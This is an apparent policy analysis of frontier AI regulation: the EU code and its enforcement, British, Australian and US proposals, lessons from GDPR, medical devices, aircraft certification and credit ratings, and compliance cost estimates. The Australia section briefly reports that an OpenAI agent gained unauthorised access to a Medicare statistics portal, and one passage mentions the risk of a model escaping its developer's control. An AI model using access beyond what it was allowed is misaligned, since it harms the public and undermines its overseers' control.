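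The code's safety chapter requires a developer to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model is released. The developer must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Neither the Act nor SB 53 requires outside evaluation. The developer can release the model without the AI Office approving the report, so the code is not a licensing scheme.

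By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. A year earlier, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26. Companies may withdraw at any time. xAI, which called the copyright rules overreach, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

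Meta did not sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go further at least on outside evaluators, since the Act lets developers test their own models and the code usually doesn't. But Meta could keep its own methods if it persuaded the Commission that they were adequate. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list of signatories. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, an accusation that Meta's refusal weakens.

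Refusing to sign the code seems to have caused Meta little trouble so far beyond legal work. The AI Office had no enforcement powers over these models until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On 24 August 2026 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. If the office follows up mainly with companies that haven't signed, staying out will become more burdensome.

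### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand access to a model, evaluate it, restrict it or have it recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, far more than the $1 million penalties in California.

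These are powers to prohibit or punish, and a developer can release a model without waiting for permission. Using them also requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could examine a few models closely but would struggle to examine every model above the threshold, so the office has good reason to rely on the code and on outside evaluators.

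The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, as DLA Piper noted.

One of the changes suits the largest labs. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office alone now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model. OpenAI can therefore deal mainly with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model inside it. A start-up that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model may still have to deal with national authorities.

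The Omnibus gives smaller companies some relief, but hardly any of it helps a small frontier developer. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, lists simpler documentation and quality management, and proportionate penalties, for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small business. The simpler paperwork is for high-risk systems. The penalty relief is in Article 99, whereas fines on developers of general-purpose models come under Article 101. A developer with €100 million in sales still faces a ceiling of €15 million, even though 3% of its sales would be €3 million. The Commission probably would not go that high, because it has to keep fines proportionate.

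The EU AI Act excuses open-weight developers from some documentation if their licence is free and open. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties as OpenAI.

### The missing standard

European standards bodies have so far concentrated on high-risk systems, and their delays were one reason for postponing the rules for those systems. The procedure is slow by design, because experts draft the text and map each part to the legal provision it covers, consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping, and national standards bodies vote.

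The Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that speed, a standard for frontier models requested in January 2027 would arrive in 2031. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" if a standard is late, and help smaller firms take part in standard-setting. The AI Office must review the code of practice at least every two years, and even that may be too slow for frontier AI.

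A standard that carries a presumption of conformity is very valuable to the companies that shape it. The American makers of steel conduit packed a meeting when much less was at stake. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns the official standards bodies, and the case for openness will be even stronger if they start writing tests for frontier models.

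### Estimates of what compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the Act date from 2021, before legislators added the rules for frontier models. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated for the Commission which tasks the draft law would create, how many hours each would take and what the staff would cost. For a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, it put compliance at €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost.

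The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, applied the 17% to forecasts of AI spending and concluded that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the 17% was a maximum for companies with none of the required safeguards, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk.

Neither figure is much help in estimating costs for frontier developers. These companies already test for many of the same risks, and the number of risk assessors they need does not rise in proportion to the cost of a training run. The Commission expects signing the code to reduce companies' administrative burden but does not estimate by how much. Any precise cost quoted for a frontier developer is therefore probably an extrapolation from rules for something else.

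### Britain and the voluntary pledges

Britain relies on cooperation with developers. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. But in October 2026 the government's AI Security Institute still described its job as working with developers on best practice, and said it did not seek to mandate requirements.

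The institute tests models that developers choose to share, and it can advise a company to delay a release but cannot order it to. This keeps the barrier to entry about as low as it can be, since a newcomer can decline testing, but the institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

Voluntary promises can influence later laws. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that Britain hosted with South Korea. CSIS compared the commitments with eight laws, bills and proposals and found the same four duties in all nine: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The British approach may have had more effect on legislation in the EU and California than in Britain.

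The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a newer pledge, is weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge lacks means of enforcement.

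The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, after King Charles brought AI companies together in Scotland. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to the ten principles, which include human control and fairness. The principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Even the White House accord now has deadlines, starting with internal safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships by 31 December, though LaCasse could not say what would happen to a company that missed them.

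### Australia's mandatory standards

Australia decided to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Two of the recommendations were to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and to consider criminal penalties for egregious violations.

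On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and binding rules for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six obligations:

- keep models secure while they are being built and once they are in use
- look for serious risks and deal with them
- let independent evaluators test the models
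- tell the government quickly about any major incident
- publish a safety framework that also covers security
- keep up with changes in the standards

The government expects to legislate in early 2027 but has not decided which models the rules will cover or how large the penalties will be. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department is developing the country's mandatory AI standards, so officials may have more control over the text than EU officials had over the code, which outside experts wrote.

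Regulatory capture is a less plausible explanation here than in the United States, because Australia has no leading frontier developer to protect. The rules could still favour the American leaders over newcomers. If the regulator accepts evaluations that companies have already commissioned under the EU code, OpenAI and Google would have little extra to do, while a challenger that had never sold in Europe would have to commission its first evaluation. If the regulator demands separate Australian tests, some developers may delay releasing their latest model there, because the country has only about 28 million people.

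The announcement did not settle whether an evaluation must be finished before release, or what happens if a model does badly. Australia will have something close to the EU code with penalties attached if companies only have to give evaluators access, but it will have product approval if a model must pass before release.

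## What licensing and shared standards did in other industries

The EU's duties for frontier developers have applied only since August 2025, and California's only since January 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect on competition. Other industries have had similar rules for longer. The closest parallels are European privacy law, American approval of medical devices, aircraft certification and credit ratings.

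### Privacy law and the suppliers that websites kept

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising space, count visitors or play videos, and many of these suppliers receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a French visitor, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. Within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) taking effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

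To see which suppliers lost out, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Two suppliers that each have half the market give an index of 50² + 50² = 5,000. If one grows to 80% and the other shrinks to 20%, the index rises to 6,800. For all website suppliers, the index rose by 17% in that first week, from 146 to 171. For advertising suppliers, it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. These figures are low, partly because a site can use many suppliers at once, but the change was sudden.

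Google and Facebook account for the entire increase in concentration. Among the remaining suppliers, concentration fell by 6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

The GDPR can favor large suppliers such as Google, although the EU did not write it for that purpose. Fixed compliance costs hurt small suppliers, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the law also affects which suppliers websites choose. A website that shares data with a careless supplier takes a legal risk itself. If it has to cut its list, it will probably keep the supplier with the best product or the one it most trusts to comply, and both are likely to be large. Visitors' choices don't seem to explain the rise in supplier concentration, because it was almost as large at sites without a privacy pop-up as at sites with one.

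By the end of 2018 the average site was using as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration was back to its old level, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. The websites may have panicked at first and then calmed down, or they may have concluded that the law was safe to ignore, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020. If they thought it was safe to ignore, the effect could last longer under a law that someone enforces. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the GDPR affected websites worldwide and left no clean comparison group, and its figures for the first week are the most reliable.

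The effect on new products was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they accounted for only about 3% of usage. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, Waldfogel, who co-wrote the study, says their exit is "not a big deal" because they had so few users.

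He is more worried about the apps that nobody launched. The number of new apps fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, 40%. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the extra cost would mainly have stopped the failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy. Privacy did improve somewhat, as the share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, fell from about 50% to 44%.

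This study also lacks a good comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. The law may have changed behaviour worldwide, or something else may have contributed. A change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation, since the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by half. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were also about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not, which suggests the law played a part.

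The apps disappeared because the GDPR covered hobbyists as well as large companies. A compute threshold would exempt small AI developers, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will not abandon its model over the cost of a data protection officer. The loss of those apps is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier AI law would do, unless the law also put duties on the many small firms that build products on other companies' models.

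The website study is more relevant. Customers may still be wary of a start-up that a threshold exempts from the law. A hospital choosing between a model with a published government evaluation and one too small to need an evaluation may well pick the first, and its lawyers will find that choice easier to defend.

### Medical devices: the first firm waits longest

In the United States, makers of high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. The first firm has the hardest time under this system, although critics of AI licensing often assume that approval protects the first firm to get it.

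Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories by design and use. The first device in a category spent 34% (7.2 months) longer under review than the first one submitted after its approval. The comparison controls for the year, the firm, its experience with the FDA and whether the device qualified for a faster review. For drugs the pattern was reversed, and each later place in the queue was associated with a review about 2% longer.

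Stern found little support for the obvious explanation that the FDA needs time to understand a new technology. The FDA may put an implanted defibrillator in a new category if its maker changes the design enough, even though reviewers have known how defibrillators work since the 1980s. Among heart devices, being first in one of these administrative categories was still associated with a delay of five to seven months, while being the first of a broader kind of device added no measurable delay.

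The main difficulty seems to be that neither the firm nor the FDA knows what a good device application looks like. The rules for drug trials are fairly standard, but a device trial can take many forms, and the FDA often asks for more data after a firm has applied. The first firm to apply pays to work out the requirements, and its competitors then use what it learned.

Written guidance can shorten regulatory reviews considerably. In 2008, after approving several drug-eluting stents (tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine), the FDA published its criteria for them. The average review then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Stern compared four kinds of heart device that received guidance with similar devices that did not, and estimated that guidance cut reviews by about 6.1 months, or 41%. The exact figure is uncertain because only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and the FDA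 may have chosen categories where reviews were about to get faster anyway. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also found that guidance meaningfully shortened reviews.

Approval can still be hard on newcomers. By one of Stern's definitions, small private firms made up about 10% of the pioneers in heart devices but 19% of the followers, presumably because they could not afford the wait. Under another definition, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. But a pioneer has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, which helps compensate for the longer wait. The extra 7.2 months is about 16% of that period.

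Relaxing the rules helped small firms much more clearly. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA had moved to a less strict category with similar types that it had not. When the FDA moved a type from its strictest category to the middle one, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600%, and small, inexperienced firms accounted for the largest gains in innovation. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly.

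When the FDA moved devices from the middle category to the lightest one, serious incidents fell. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by citing compliance with FDA rules once those rules no longer applied. The safety gains came mainly from large firms, which have more to lose in court than a small firm that can go bankrupt. This is evidence for the view, shared by OpenAI and Amodei, that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

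Rogers's study is much weaker evidence for leaving frontier models unregulated. It covered mature products whose faults doctors and engineers already understood, and Rogers warns that easing the rules early in a technology's life can increase the risk. Frontier models are more like the pioneers Stern studied. The leading companies would be the first to learn what an AI regulator requires, and a challenger could follow more cheaply if the regulator published what it had learned. The White House has not published its testing framework, so the framework gives challengers no such help.

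AI moves too fast for the rest of the comparison to hold. A device maker can accept waiting seven extra months to get nearly four years alone on the market, but a frontier model may be out of date within seven months. The leading labs also expect to help write the tests, so they may face less uncertainty than a device pioneer did.

### Aircraft: the manufacturer's staff as inspectors

People who want compulsory approval for AI often point to aviation, as Amodei did in June, because of its safety record. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight at about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, down from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Certification accounts for only part of the improvement. Engines and air traffic control also got better, and investigators publish the causes of crashes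 so that the whole industry can learn from them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliner designs in the United States, has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to make checks on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually, but from 2009 Boeing ran its own unit, choosing and managing the members under FAA supervision. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of a few dozen.

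The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the plane worldwide.

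The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had first designed the software to make small adjustments at high speed, then extended it to make much larger ones at low speed, but the documents it gave the FAA did not make the change clear. The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its specialists had understood it.

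The FAA had also delegated more of the certification plans to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, was harsher. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

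Another official committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, reached a different conclusion in January 2020. It considered delegation effective and recommended keeping it, since the FAA could not replace so many specialists and the system had coincided with decades of improving safety. Both views have some merit. Delegation had worked well for most aircraft parts, which change slowly and are understood by the FAA's engineers, but it failed for a new and dangerous feature, where the agency most needed to make its own assessment.

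Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit. Before it delegates decisions on critical new features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law lets the FAA fine managers who pressure the unit's members.

Certification gave Boeing an advantage over newcomers. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to the 737's original 1967 certificate, so some parts it had not changed could meet older standards. A new company with a similar plane would have had to meet all current standards. An AI law could give established AI companies the same advantage by treating a new model as an update of an approved one.

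Frontier AI has too few developers to need delegation on this scale. Khan made this argument about OpenAI's plan for certified assessors, and it applies even more strongly to a company's own staff. The embedded evaluators Amodei wants would reverse Boeing's arrangement by working inside the company without being its employees. They could still miss a change like the one to MCAS if nobody told them about it.

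The larger difference is in how much inspectors know about the risks. Aviation regulators expect that a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers use decades of data on materials and parts to estimate whether a design meets that standard. AI evaluators have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Compulsory approval would not by itself give AI a safety record like aviation's.

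### Credit ratings: official recognition without good judgement

Credit rating agencies are the closest precedent for licensed AI evaluators. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1975 the SEC began using their ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, to keep brokers from relying on one that gave every borrower triple-A, the highest grade. The SEC recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch almost immediately, and other regulators adopted the same list.

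The SEC did not set formal criteria for recognition. In practice an agency had to show that investors across the country already used its ratings, which was hard while those ratings had no official value. In *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), the economist Lawrence White counts only four more recognitions over the next 25 years. Mergers then brought the number of recognized agencies back to three.

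The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's started in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

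The damage was greatest in mortgage securities, which banks designed with a particular rating in mind. A bank could ask several agencies for a provisional opinion and hire the most generous, which is the same problem as evaluator shopping in AI. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

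More competition among reviewers can make reviews less reliable when the company under review chooses the reviewer. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Licensing more AI evaluators could have the same effect if developers continued to choose among them.

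Congress first addressed entry, with a 2006 law that replaced the SEC's informal process with published requirements and a 90-day deadline for acting on an application. About ten agencies are now registered, but the original three still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings. They have kept an advantage that the legal barrier helped to create over three decades.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to improve the quality of credit ratings by creating an SEC office to inspect the rating agencies every year and requiring regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. It also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits over ratings printed in the documents used to sell bonds to the public. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings, which threatened to freeze part of the bond market, and the SEC quickly stopped requiring ratings in those documents. This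 makes the FRONTIER Act's protection of evaluators from lawsuits look more reasonable.

The Senate had voted for a bolder remedy, an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board, rather than the banks, would have chosen the rating agencies for securities like the mortgage deals. Anthropic suggests much the same for AI evaluators. The final law required the SEC to study assignment and adopt a system of that kind unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never introduced assignment, so there is still no good evidence of how well it works on a large scale.

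The rating agencies made bad judgements because regulations guaranteed demand for ratings whether or not investors trusted them, and issuers chose which agency to pay. The FRONTIER Act would recreate both conditions for AI evaluators, although evaluators could lose their licences for approving a dangerous model.

The comparison with rating agencies is weaker in one way because there are few frontier developers. An AI evaluator might examine a few models a year and could study each one properly, while in 2006 Moody's was giving triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. CAISI could also test the same models as a check. But the comparison is stronger in another way, because an evaluator would depend more on each client. A rating agency had many clients, while an evaluator of frontier models would have perhaps five. If each paid the same fee, losing one would cost the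 evaluator a fifth of its income.

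## The proposals compared: who gains and who pays

Of the plans for frontier AI, only Hassabis's would clearly require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and only once its tests became compulsory. Amodei's November outline might go further, and Australia has not decided whether to require permission. The other plans let developers release models without it, but differ on who checks the developers' work and what happens if that work is bad.

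| Proposal, body or law | Whom does it cover? | What needs permission? | Who writes the standard? | Who judges? | What follows failure? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | The most capable models, threshold unspecified | Nothing, but CAISI must test before release | CAISI, with developers and others | CAISI and hired auditors | Published findings, then the developer decides | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for audits |
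| Anthropic's framework (June) | Above 10^25 FLOP, with high revenue or research spending | Nothing | Developers, within legal minimums | Independent evaluators, then an agency or court | Fines or a ban on new releases | Developers, a shared fund or taxpayers |
| Amodei's outline (November) | Frontier developers | Possibly training and release above set capabilities | A qualified agency | The agency or testers it licenses | Blocked release or training | Developers bear the delay |
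| Hassabis's plan (July) | Models above set benchmark scores | Release, once tests are compulsory | A private body under federal supervision | The same body | No US release | Mostly the industry |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Its members | Nothing | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Certified auditors, perhaps the authority too | Undecided | Undecided |
| US voluntary testing | Developers that agree to it | Nothing | Federal officials | CAISI and security agencies | No formal penalty | Taxpayers, though developers bear the delay |
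| White House accord | Six signatories | Nothing | Each company | The company's own auditor | Bad publicity | Each company |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Nothing, though two states require registration | Each developer | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois | Fines | Developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for richer developers | Nothing | Developers, within federal minimums | Auditors, licensed evaluators and the commerce secretary | Fines or a suspension order | Developers |
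| EU Act and code | Above 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | Independent experts wrote the code | The AI Office, helped by outside evaluators | Fines, restrictions or recall | Developers |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Developers that volunteer | Nothing | The institute | The institute | Advice | Taxpayers |
| Australia's planned law | Frontier companies operating there | Undecided | The government | A regulator and independent evaluators | Penalties, size undecided | Undecided |

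### Where the plans disagree

The leading companies disagree less than they did in June about whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint ruled that out, but OpenAI now supports the FRONTIER Act, which allows it. The companies disagree more about training. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls Amodei's November outline close to a licence to train, and points out that OpenAI's essay of the same day mentions neither a government role nor enforcement. A leading company that has to stop training may lose its lead, so one that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for the government to have the power to stop training. But an agency that listened mainly to the leading companies could use that power against a challenger.

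The proposals also differ on whether the testing body should be public or private. Lawfare argues for private bodies under federal supervision, a model financial regulators have used for nearly a century. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency instead. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when a government stretches laws written for other industries to cover new technology. They point out that AI companies depend on cloud services, app stores and search engines, and that Congress never dealt with the power of the companies that own them. Even a fair testing body would leave Google in control of a cloud service and an app store that some of its rivals need.

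A federal ceiling that overrode the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would mainly save money for the largest developers, because those laws already exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. The usual argument for a ceiling, that a patchwork of state rules would crush start-ups, is therefore weak for frontier safety laws. The Center for American Progress (2025) warned that preemption could entrench the industry's power by weakening state regulators.

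One compromise would be to override state laws only for a limited time. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would override state laws on developing models for three years but leave laws on their use in place, according to TensorFeed. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues that even three years is too long, because states working in parallel will try ideas that a single regulator never would. The politics have become more favorable to Weinberg's position, with Democrats taking control of both houses of Congress in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

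### What compliance would cost

If complying with a frontier AI law cost every covered developer $20 million a year, the burden would depend almost entirely on the developer's size.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | $100 million | Nothing, because it is exempt |
| Just above the threshold | $500 million | 4% |
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% |
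| Anthropic, at its early-summer 2026 rate | $47 billion | 0.04% |

The $20 million and the first three companies are illustrative. The last revenue figure is Anthropic's own, as reported by Evans (2026). The company multiplied its sales over 28 days by 13 to get a yearly rate.

Developers rarely publish what their evaluations and audits cost, but $20 million a year per developer seems a reasonable guess, based on two other figures. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, which is $20 million for each of five frontier developers, although CAISI also has other work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that salary, $20 million would pay for 50 people.

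Compliance adds proportionally less to the cost of larger training runs. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and compliance adds 14%. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, it adds 1.4%. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, costs about $14 million, which is less than the cost of compliance. A small lab would not need 50 people to assess one model, but the EU has no revenue exemption, so that is where fixed costs are most likely to hurt a small developer.

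A threshold also makes costs jump suddenly. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but faces a $20 million bill. The FRONTIER Act makes the jump less abrupt by adding duties in stages.

Delaying a release can cost the leading developers far more than testing does. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or $4.7 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost it about $390 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue that expected the same 10% increase would lose about $4 million. Each would lose 0.8% of a year's revenue, so a delay does not automatically favour large companies as a fixed fee does. The exception is a start-up with nothing else to sell. If it expected its first model to earn $500 million a year, the same delay would cost it about $41 million, and it would still have to pay its staff.

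### Who gains and who loses

The leading companies would gain a single set of rules and an official evaluation to show customers. Cautious buyers may value that highly, as websites did when they kept Google after the GDPR. The companies could lose control over their own release dates, and eventually over their training runs.

The American laws would place little burden on second-tier developers such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France, neither of which appeared on Epoch AI's May list of models above 10^26 FLOP. They have more to fear from a de facto licence, because a bank might refuse to buy a model that no recognised body had tested. But strict American rules could help them outside the United States. Nolan (2026) reported in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had spent years planning for a foreign government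 to cut off access to frontier models. The US government did so in June, when its export controls forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models. Mistral markets itself as a non-American alternative, according to Fortune (2026), and offers open-weight models that customers can inspect.

Open-weight developers have the support of powerful companies. In the summer, Nvidia led an industry letter, posted by Microsoft (2026), arguing that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. theCUBE Research noted that every signatory would profit. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft sells the cloud services, and software firms such as Replit build on cheap models. It also listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that had not signed. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reported that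 by 27 July Anthropic was the only one of the biggest companies that had not signed.

According to Willison, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would especially hurt Chinese developers if they rely on American models' outputs to keep up. A release rule would affect them much less, because an American user can download a Chinese model that its developer never submitted for testing. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the consultancy Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the year to June 2026. Strict rules for American companies alone could therefore send some customers to models that nobody has tested properly.

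Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, however dangerous. He complains that some critics object even to a bill that in practice restricts only closed labs. He is right that an unconditional exemption would defeat the purpose of such a law, but a law could still exempt open models that are well behind the frontier.

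Firms that build products on other companies' models gain from competition among developers. Doctorow (2026) reports in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that he asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. They all said they could switch with a click. A rule that removed half the suppliers would cost these firms more than any paperwork would.

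Evaluators would gain most obviously, because a law would guarantee them customers. If five developers each spent $20 million a year on outside evaluation, the market would be worth $100 million a year. Karpf doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. If developers pay them as much as their own engineers, they depend on the developers' money, but if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they are judging. A common fund would solve the problem of dependence, but it would also have to pay evaluators enough to keep them from seeking those jobs.

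Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a capability threshold would not. This gives Nvidia a reason to prefer Amodei's plan to the AI Futures Project's, though it has shown little enthusiasm for either. A cap might reduce demand less than this suggests, since a company barred from using its chips for research could use them to serve customers.

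The public would get safer models if the tests work, but would pay through taxes and higher prices and wait longer for new releases. According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. That figure does not show how long a delay they would tolerate, or whether they trust OpenAI to help write the rules.

### Do delays help leaders or followers?

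Amodei says Anthropic's version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. Amodei wrote on X in August that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

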